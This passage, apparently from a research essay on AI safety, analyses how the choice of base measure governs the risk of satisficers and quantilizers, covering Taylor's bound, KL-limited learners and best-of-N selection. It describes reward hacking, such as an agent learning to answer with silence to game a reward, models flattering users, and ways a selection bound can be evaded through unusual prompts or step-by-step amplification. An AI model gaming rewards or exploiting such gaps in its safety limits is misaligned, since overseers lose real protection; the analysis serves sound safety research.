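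If we use a complete record of the agent's behaviour, we can distinguish perfectly between any two fixed sequences of actions, however similar they are. No two sequences then count as closer than any other two, and we are back to counting them. A record can also be too coarse. If it shows only whether the medicine arrived, we can't use it to distinguish the break-in from a lawful plan with the same chance of success.

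### Maximum entropy

Under the principle of maximum entropy, we choose the most spread-out distribution that fits what we know. On a finite list with no further information, that distribution gives every item equal weight, so the result depends on how finely the list divides the plans.

When r is continuous, the distribution with the highest entropy also depends on the scale used for r. If f is the density of r, the usual formula for entropy is −∫ f log f dr. In the electricity example, this is highest when f is constant, so the risk is 0.505. If we apply the formula to the density of log r instead, entropy is highest when that density is constant, and the risk is 0.151.

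We can make the formula independent of the scale by comparing f with a reference density m:

**relative entropy = −∫ f log(f / m) dr**

Relabelling now changes the density m along with f, so the ratio f/m stays the same. But without further information, entropy is highest when f is proportional to m, so maximizing it returns the reference measure we put in.

Additional facts can reduce the influence of the reference measure without eliminating it. Suppose we require the average draw to be 20 units. The maximum-entropy distribution is then proportional to m e^(−λr), with λ chosen so that the average is 20. The risk is about 7.7% if m gives equal weight to each unit and about 13.2% if m gives equal weight to each doubling. The gap is much smaller than before, but the logarithmic scale now gives the higher risk.

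Shackel and Rowbottom, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, conclude that the maximum entropy principle solves the chord paradox no better than the principle of indifference does. They also find a new "revenge" chord paradox that arises only for maximum entropy.

### What to believe and which randomizer to run

Bertrand's puzzle is about what we should believe about a chord when we don't know how someone chose it. The designer of a uniformly random satisficer instead has to decide what program to run. Norton explains in *Problems for Probability* that mechanical randomizers such as dice cause no difficulty, because we make the dice perfect cubes and roll them vigorously, so the probabilities are unambiguous.

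Any program the designer specifies likewise has a definite risk. In the electricity example, the risk is 0.505 if the program chooses evenly on r, 0.151 if it chooses evenly on log r, and 0.010 if it chooses evenly on 1/r.

But ignorance no longer justifies that value. In a passage that Shackel quotes, van Fraassen observes that we do not need the principle of indifference if someone tells us which parameter has a uniform distribution. The principle was meant to supply that information when it was missing. A satisficer's designer supplies it by writing the program, so "I had no reason to prefer any plan" does not explain why the program gives equal weight to each unit rather than to each doubling.

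Bertrand's puzzle still arises for an outsider who has to estimate the risk without knowing which program the designer chose. If the outsider considers the three programs equally likely, the estimate is the average of their risks, or 0.222. Adding a fourth program that chooses evenly on r², with a risk of 0.750, raises the estimate to 0.354. The estimate therefore depends on which programs the outsider lists, just as the risk depends on the designer's list of plans.

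### The case against a natural measure for plans

Four premises imply that no natural measure determines the risk when both dangerous and harmless plans are acceptable: a natural measure must come from the problem; the problem includes no random process; without one, only symmetries could determine the plans' weights; and no symmetry maps a dangerous plan to a harmless one.

Someone could appeal to convention instead of demanding that the measure come from the problem. *Yet Another Paradox Paper* points out that in geometry, "at random" means according to the canonical measure of the surrounding space if nobody specifies a method. This convention settles Bertrand's example of a random number between 0 and 100 in favour of 1/2. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks the phrase is meaningless without a stated method. But mathematicians have no comparable convention for plans, and agreeing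 on one would not show that the planning problem requires it.

Sassoli de Bianchi's view that the physical model supplies the measure suggests an objection to the claim that the problem includes no random process. An agent that already exists has a mechanism that generates its plans, and that mechanism gives every plan a real probability. This is correct, and those probabilities are the right ones for assessing a particular agent. But the measure is then specific to that agent, and another agent with the same goal, threshold and available plans could have a different mechanism and a different risk.

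It may also seem too strict to let only symmetries fix the weights. The Jeffreys prior is based on how well we can tell policies apart, and maximum entropy needs only a list of the options. Either could be persuasive where the problem settles what it requires. For instance, if an agent can affect the world only by pressing one of ten buttons, each of which carries out a complete plan, equal weight on the buttons is the obvious choice. But adding an eleventh button that does the same as the tenth would bring back the problem of duplicates.

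Card games provide the best objection to the premise about symmetries. Shuffling can turn a winning hand into a losing one, yet we accept that all hands are equally likely. Jaynes justifies this by arguing that the problem doesn't specify the order of the deck before the shuffle, so the answer can't depend on that order. But he adds that his argument doesn't prove that real hands will follow this distribution. If they didn't, we would say that someone hadn't shuffled the cards properly. The symmetry between winning and losing hands is a feature of a good shuffle, which people perform deliberately to make the game fair. A designer could shuffle a list of plans just as thoroughly, but would first have to decide which plans to list and how many times to list each one.

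## Choosing the measure for safety

A designer who cannot find a natural measure can still choose one for its effect on the risk. For example, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer samples from the best fraction q of a base distribution, which the designer chooses without claiming that it is uniform in any sense. Sampling this way limits how much more harm the agent can do than the base distribution would.

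### Taylor's bound

Let m be the base distribution, with a total weight of one, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer picks plan a. Plans above the utility cut-off keep their relative weights but now share the whole probability instead of a fraction q of it, so each becomes 1/q times as likely. A plan at the cut-off gets at most this much, and plans below it get nothing. So for every plan,

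**Q(a) ≤ m(a) / q**

Now give each plan a cost c(a) of zero or more, which stands for any harm that the utility function leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding over all plans gives

**expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the base distribution / q**

According to MIRI, a quantilizer that samples from the best 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of its base distribution, and one that samples from the best 1% has at most 100 times the expected cost. This bound holds for every nonnegative cost function, so it applies even when the costs are unknown.

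This guarantee does not hold for an agent that picks some plan more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, since all the harm might come from that one plan. Among agents that stay within the limit, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility, because it gives the best plans as much probability as the limit allows.

The bound fails if hidden effects can also be good. Suppose half of a person's plans do 100 units of unlisted harm and the other half prevent 100 units. The average harm is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half and do 100 units of harm on average. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

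A uniformly random satisficer that uses m as its reference measure has a similar limit. The dangerous plans that are acceptable can't have more weight than all the dangerous plans together, so

**risk = m(D ∩ S) / m(S) ≤ m(D) / m(S)**

If one plan in a million from the base distribution is dangerous and one in a hundred is acceptable, the risk is at most one in ten thousand. In the medicine example, the risk equals the bound under all three measures, because the only dangerous plan is also acceptable.

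If acceptable plans are rarer than dangerous ones, the bound is above one and doesn't limit the risk. For example, if one plan in a million is dangerous and one in ten million is acceptable, anywhere from none to all of the acceptable plans could be dangerous. This is a serious limitation for goals as hard as Rob Bensinger's, because people hardly ever produce a plan that would achieve whole-brain emulation. Lowering the threshold makes the bound informative again, but the agent then achieves less.

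We also have to establish how rare dangerous plans are. We need to draw about three million plans from the base distribution without finding a dangerous one to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

### Carrying the distribution along

Taylor's bound survives any relabelling, as long as we relabel the base distribution together with the plans. If g gives every plan a new label, the carried-along distribution m′ gives each relabelled set the weight of the original:

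**m′(gA) = m(A)**

Once the distribution over plans is fixed, describing the plans differently doesn't change the weights of the dangerous and acceptable sets, so the risk stays the same. Suppose human operators draw more than 50 units of electricity in 2% of the jobs that reach the threshold. An agent that samples from their acceptable plans has a risk of 2%, whether its designer records units, logarithms or reciprocals. The change-of-variables rule still applies, but it now converts an existing distribution from one description to another.

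Duplicates also don't increase the risk here. If people would break into the customs database one time in 10,000, then listing the break-in separately for 91 start times divides this probability among 91 entries without adding to it. How finely plans are described can still affect which ones are acceptable, as in the port example.

This removes the dependence on labels, but the designer still has to choose the distribution. Quantilization depends strongly on this choice, as MIRI warned. For example, an AI system told to cure cancer might reduce cancer rates by spreading some other fatal illness. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if its base distribution gives such bizarre plans low probability, and the same goes for seizing resources or handing the decision to a maximizer. A uniform base distribution is not guaranteed to give these plans low probability, and Turner's counting result applies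 to quantilizers that use one.

### Human behaviour as the source

People seldom do catastrophic things on purpose, which makes their behaviour an attractive base distribution. But it is not obvious what distribution a person's behaviour has. In an online discussion of quantilizers, one participant asked what would happen if machine learning became good enough to predict people almost perfectly. The model would then predict that a person in a given situation will almost certainly do X, leaving hardly any variation to sample from. If the model is less accurate, the spread in its predictions partly reflects the learning algorithm rather than the person.

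For example, if the model gives plan X a probability of 99.99%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 still picks X at least 99% of the time. The other plans have a combined probability of 0.01%, and the quantilizer can multiply this by at most 1/q = 100, which gives 1%.

One participant replied that people often fail to take an option merely because it didn't occur to them. A designer could therefore vary the starting conditions and collect the choices that result. For example, the model could predict what the person would do with the options in a different order, in a slightly warmer room, or after thinking of a random word. The participant granted that this can go wrong, since changing the temperature would worsen a decision about whether to wear a jacket. Somebody also has to decide which conditions to vary and by how much, which is again a choice of measure, though it may be easier to justify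 for a particular task.

Another participant proposed weighting each action by how little it would affect the world, which would avoid modelling people. But a penalty for impact doesn't determine how many times to count an action. If all 91 versions of the break-in have the same penalty, together they still get 91 times the weight of one version.

In 2019, Carey tested quantilizers on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks whose stated goal differed from the real one. The quantilizers ranked recorded episodes by the stated goal, and small neural networks learned to imitate the highest-ranked fraction.

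| Task | Recorded episodes | Stated goal | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | 901 | Be far to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | 3,835 | Lean forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Play video pinball without trapping the ball | 380 | Score points | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

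In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the real goal than a reinforcement learner that maximized the stated one. In the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, while larger values of q brought little improvement. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. This was surprising for pinball, the only task that satisfied the conditions for Taylor's guarantee.

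The guarantee applies to an ideal quantilizer, but Carey's systems only approximated one from limited data. The best 1% is about 38 episodes in the hopping data but only about four in pinball. The experiments support the claim that a human base distribution protects against a badly stated goal, but they give much weaker support to the claim that quantilizing improves on the humans.

### Learned imitators

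An AI system that samples from human behaviour at any scale will in practice sample from a model of it. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argued that this can undo the protection. They studied a common alternative to quantilization, in which a reinforcement learner maximizes reward but must keep its KL divergence from a base model small. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probabilities to the base probabilities, averaged over what the new system does. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

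A quantilizer never raises any probability by more than a factor of 1/q, so its KL divergence from the base distribution is at most log(1/q), which is 10 nats when q is 1/22,026. But a limit on KL divergence alone is weaker, because it restricts an average rather than every plan. If an outcome has a base probability of about one in 485 million, the quantilizer reaches it at most one time in 22,026. An agent limited only to a KL divergence of 10 nats can reach it about 53% of the time, because it can use the whole allowance on that one outcome.

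Cohen and colleagues raise a further objection that also applies to quantilizers. Good training makes an imitator give reasonable probability to what people do, but it doesn't ensure zero probability for what people would never do, because the data can't rule everything out. If the imitator gives a probability of one in a million to a plan people never choose, the bound limits the quantilizer's probability of choosing that plan to a multiple of one in a million, not to zero.

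Their theorem concerns an ideal imitator that weights hypotheses by length. For each hypothesis about how people behave, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event occurs, then predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. If specifying the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the second hypothesis starts with at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the first one's weight. Data collected before the event can't change this ratio, because both hypotheses make the same predictions until then. A reinforcement learner can wait for the event and then follow the second hypothesis with only a small increase in KL divergence. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

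Cohen and colleagues then tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the unmodified model played the student. The agent earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive. With KL divergence from the base model limited to 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. Once both sides have fallen silent, the base model assigns high probability to further silence, so most of the KL divergence came at the start.

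With 10 nats, the agent did the same thing only some of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, yet the imitator gave this behaviour enough probability for the agent to adopt it within the limit. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the original model over the 10-nat agents in about 85% of cases, and over the 20-nat agents in about 89%.

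The experiment shows that an optimizer can find and amplify simple behaviour that the imitator hasn't ruled out. It did not confirm the whole theorem, which relies on near-optimal behaviour being simple in general. Silence is simple, but not because it earns a high reward.

### Language models as base distributions

More recent work has mostly used language models as the base distribution and studied how strongly a designer can select from them. A popular method, best-of-N, draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It is closely related to quantilization. The system can only choose an answer it has drawn, and the chance of drawing a given answer at least once in N tries is at most N times its base probability. Taylor's bound therefore holds with 1/q replaced by N, for any rule that picks one of the N answers.

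*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways the true quality of answers can change as selection becomes stronger. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. In the second case, true quality peaks at a strength of selection that the paper calls the hacking threshold.

A numerical example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this happens. A model can give three outputs, with probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, but a faulty reward scores them at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The rare third output has the highest score and the lowest acceptability. Applying a quantilizer to these numbers gives the following results.

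| Selection | First output | Second output | Third output | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| Best 50% | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Best 10% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Best 2% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

Mild selection helps because it removes the second output, but stronger selection concentrates on the output that the reward overrates. The best q here depends on how common overrated outputs are in the base distribution, which a designer usually doesn't know. *MONA* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in multi-step tasks, criticizes quantilization in general because the fraction is hard to tune and the correct distribution is hard to set.

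*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same problem in models that control robots. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high. The researchers kept N at 75 and spread the choice over several high-scoring candidates. The unsteered model completed tasks safely 43.8% of the time, and the better settings raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points, but very weak selection lost most of the gain. The unsteered model's violation rate was 10.3%. Taylor's bound multiplies this by 75, which gives far more than one, so the bound guarantees nothing here and any improvement in safety has to come from the scores.

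Rare errors are also hard to find by sampling from the base model. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that has a small probability of producing bad outputs, which an automated judge wrongly prefers. If that probability is 1% and training against the judge multiplies the odds of a bad output by 10,000, the trained model produces bad outputs about 99% of the time. Experts who label typical outputs of the base model will rarely see the kinds of output that the judge overrates. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead have experts label outputs that could become likely after training. In experiments on clinical notes and on flattery of users, correcting the judge with these labels reduced reward hacking, whereas labels on ordinary outputs did not.

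A language model also has a different distribution for every prompt. Suppose that a dangerous plan has a probability of one in 100 million under ordinary prompts, but one in a thousand under an unusual prompt that makes up a thousandth of all use. Its average probability over all prompts is about one in a million. With q = 0.01, the risk is at most one in a million for an ordinary prompt but can reach 10% for the unusual one. This average stays low only while the mix of prompts stays the same, and someone who wants the dangerous plan can use the unusual prompt every time.

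The risk also depends on the length of the plan. If each step of a written plan has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, a plan of 1,000 steps has about a one-in-a-thousand chance. At q = 0.01, the bound on the risk is then 10%, compared with 0.01% for a single step. Cohen and colleagues also found that a total KL budget does not become stricter over a longer conversation. With a budget of 10 nats, silence was about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and with 20 nats it was more frequent, because the switch to silence used up budget only once and the agent then had more turns in which to benefit. They advise developers to watch the total KL divergence rather than the divergence per token (a word or part of a word).

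### Whole plans or single steps

How finely the options are divided also matters when a designer decides what the quantilizer should sample. If it samples whole plans with q = 0.1, it makes any plan at most 10 times as likely as the base distribution does. If it instead chooses each of ten steps separately, sampling from the best 10% every time, each step can become 10 times as likely, so a single plan can become 10¹⁰ times as likely.

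The factor reaches this maximum in a ten-step attack if a person would take each step with probability 1/10, given the steps before it, and each step has the highest expected utility among the available actions. The person would carry out the whole attack with a probability of one in ten billion. The step-by-step quantilizer always carries it out, while the quantilizer that samples whole plans does so with a probability of at most one in a billion.

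Step-by-step sampling is safer if the harm from each step depends only on the action taken there, and the expected harm from the person's actions doesn't depend on the earlier steps. The expected harm at each step, and therefore in total, is then at most 10 times the expected harm from the person's actions. But the harm in the attack comes from combining the steps, so this condition fails. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

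A designer could keep the total factor at 10 by sampling from the best 79.4% at each of the ten steps, since 0.794¹⁰ is about 0.1. This barely constrains each choice, and the agent gives up much of the performance that made stepwise selection attractive. For a text of 500 tokens, even keeping the best 90% at each token allows a total factor of about 8 × 10²².

The designer also has to decide how much time a whole plan covers. An agent that makes a new plan every day quantilizes ten times in ten days, and the factor of 10¹⁰ returns for any harm that builds up over that period. Repeated training has a similar effect. If each round uses the previous round's output as its base distribution, six rounds at q = 0.1 allow a factor of one million relative to the original. A plan has to cover enough time for the harm the designer is worried about to develop, but people will have carried out few comparable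 plans that last many years.

### Averaging over several measures

A designer who can't choose between several measures might average them. The average is itself another measure. It can be a sensible choice, but it needs its own justification, because the designer has to decide which measures to include, how much weight to give each, and whether to average before or after applying the threshold.

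Suppose there are two imitators. Under the first, 10% of plans are acceptable and 1% of those are dangerous. Under the second, only 0.1% are acceptable and 90% of those are dangerous. If we mix the two distributions equally and then discard unacceptable plans, nearly all the remaining plans come from the first imitator, and the risk is 1.9%. If we flip a coin to choose an imitator and then sample one of its acceptable plans, the risk is 45.5%. Adding a near-copy of the first imitator and choosing evenly among the three lowers the 45.5% to about 31%, so duplicate measures can change the risk, as duplicate plans can.

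Averaging also lets one bad member add a lot of risk. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a rule that limits this. The rule draws an output from a randomly chosen model and looks up the probability each model gives to that output. If s of the k models are assumed to be safe, it accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it gives no answer. The risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, whichever models those are.

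Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with three sources of images, one of which hid a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random gives an unsafe image a third of the time. With 30 prompts, consensus sampling returned no unsafe images. It declined to answer 37% of the time when it had one round and never when it had four. This was an easy test, because the two safe sources were the same model and so agreed about every image.

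Agreement is harder to get for long texts. Suppose two models each choose evenly among ten words at every position, and nine of those words are the same for both. Their probability distributions overlap by 90% for a one-word text, but by only about one part in 38,000 for a 100-word text, so the rule would almost never produce an answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that overlap between ordinary language models can shrink exponentially with length, and they note that harm can accumulate with repeated use. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by recording failed rounds and excluding models it identifies as unsafe for a task.

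### Requiring low risk under every measure in a class

Instead of averaging several measures, a designer could require the risk to be low under each one. This also keeps the risk low under any weighted average of them, whether the designer averages before or after applying the threshold. If the dangerous acceptable plans have at most 1% of the weight of all acceptable plans under every measure, adding the weights together can't raise that share above 1%.

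The requirement can't cover all measures if any acceptable plan is dangerous, but it can cover a limited class of them. For example, if the risk is one in 10,000 under the base distribution and the relative weights of acceptable plans change by at most a factor of 100, the earlier limit on the odds keeps the risk below 1%.

The class should contain the distributions that the finished system might have, for instance under different prompts or after further training. If it omits the distribution that the system ends up with, the result does not apply to that system. Adding scales that nobody will use makes the requirement harder to meet without making the agent safer.

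Cohen and colleagues apply this idea to imitators. Their proposed system considers all the models of human behaviour that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the true model is among the plausible ones, no action gets more probability than people would give it, so an action that people would never take gets probability zero. Under their assumptions, the probability of asking for help tends to zero over time. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a handful of trained models as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible.

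The method of Dandapanthula and colleagues suggests how to test a whole class using samples from one distribution. For each plan, take the largest probability that any measure in the class gives it. Let Z be the sum of these values, and divide by Z to get a probability distribution ρ. For every measure m in the class, we then have

**m(D) ≤ Z × ρ(D)**

With ten imitators, Z is at most ten. If dangerous plans have a probability of at most one in ten million under ρ, their probability under each imitator is at most one in a million. Z is the smallest worst-case factor that any distribution can achieve. Dandapanthula and colleagues use this construction for a class of models close to one that the judge has already trained. They concede that a designer typically can't verify that the true reward lies within the range they assume.

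If we put no limit on the class, each plan's largest possible probability is one. On a list of n plans, ρ then gives each plan a probability of 1/n, and Z equals n. The distribution that best covers every possible measure is therefore the uniform distribution over the list, which gives the break-in more weight each time somebody lists another start time for it.
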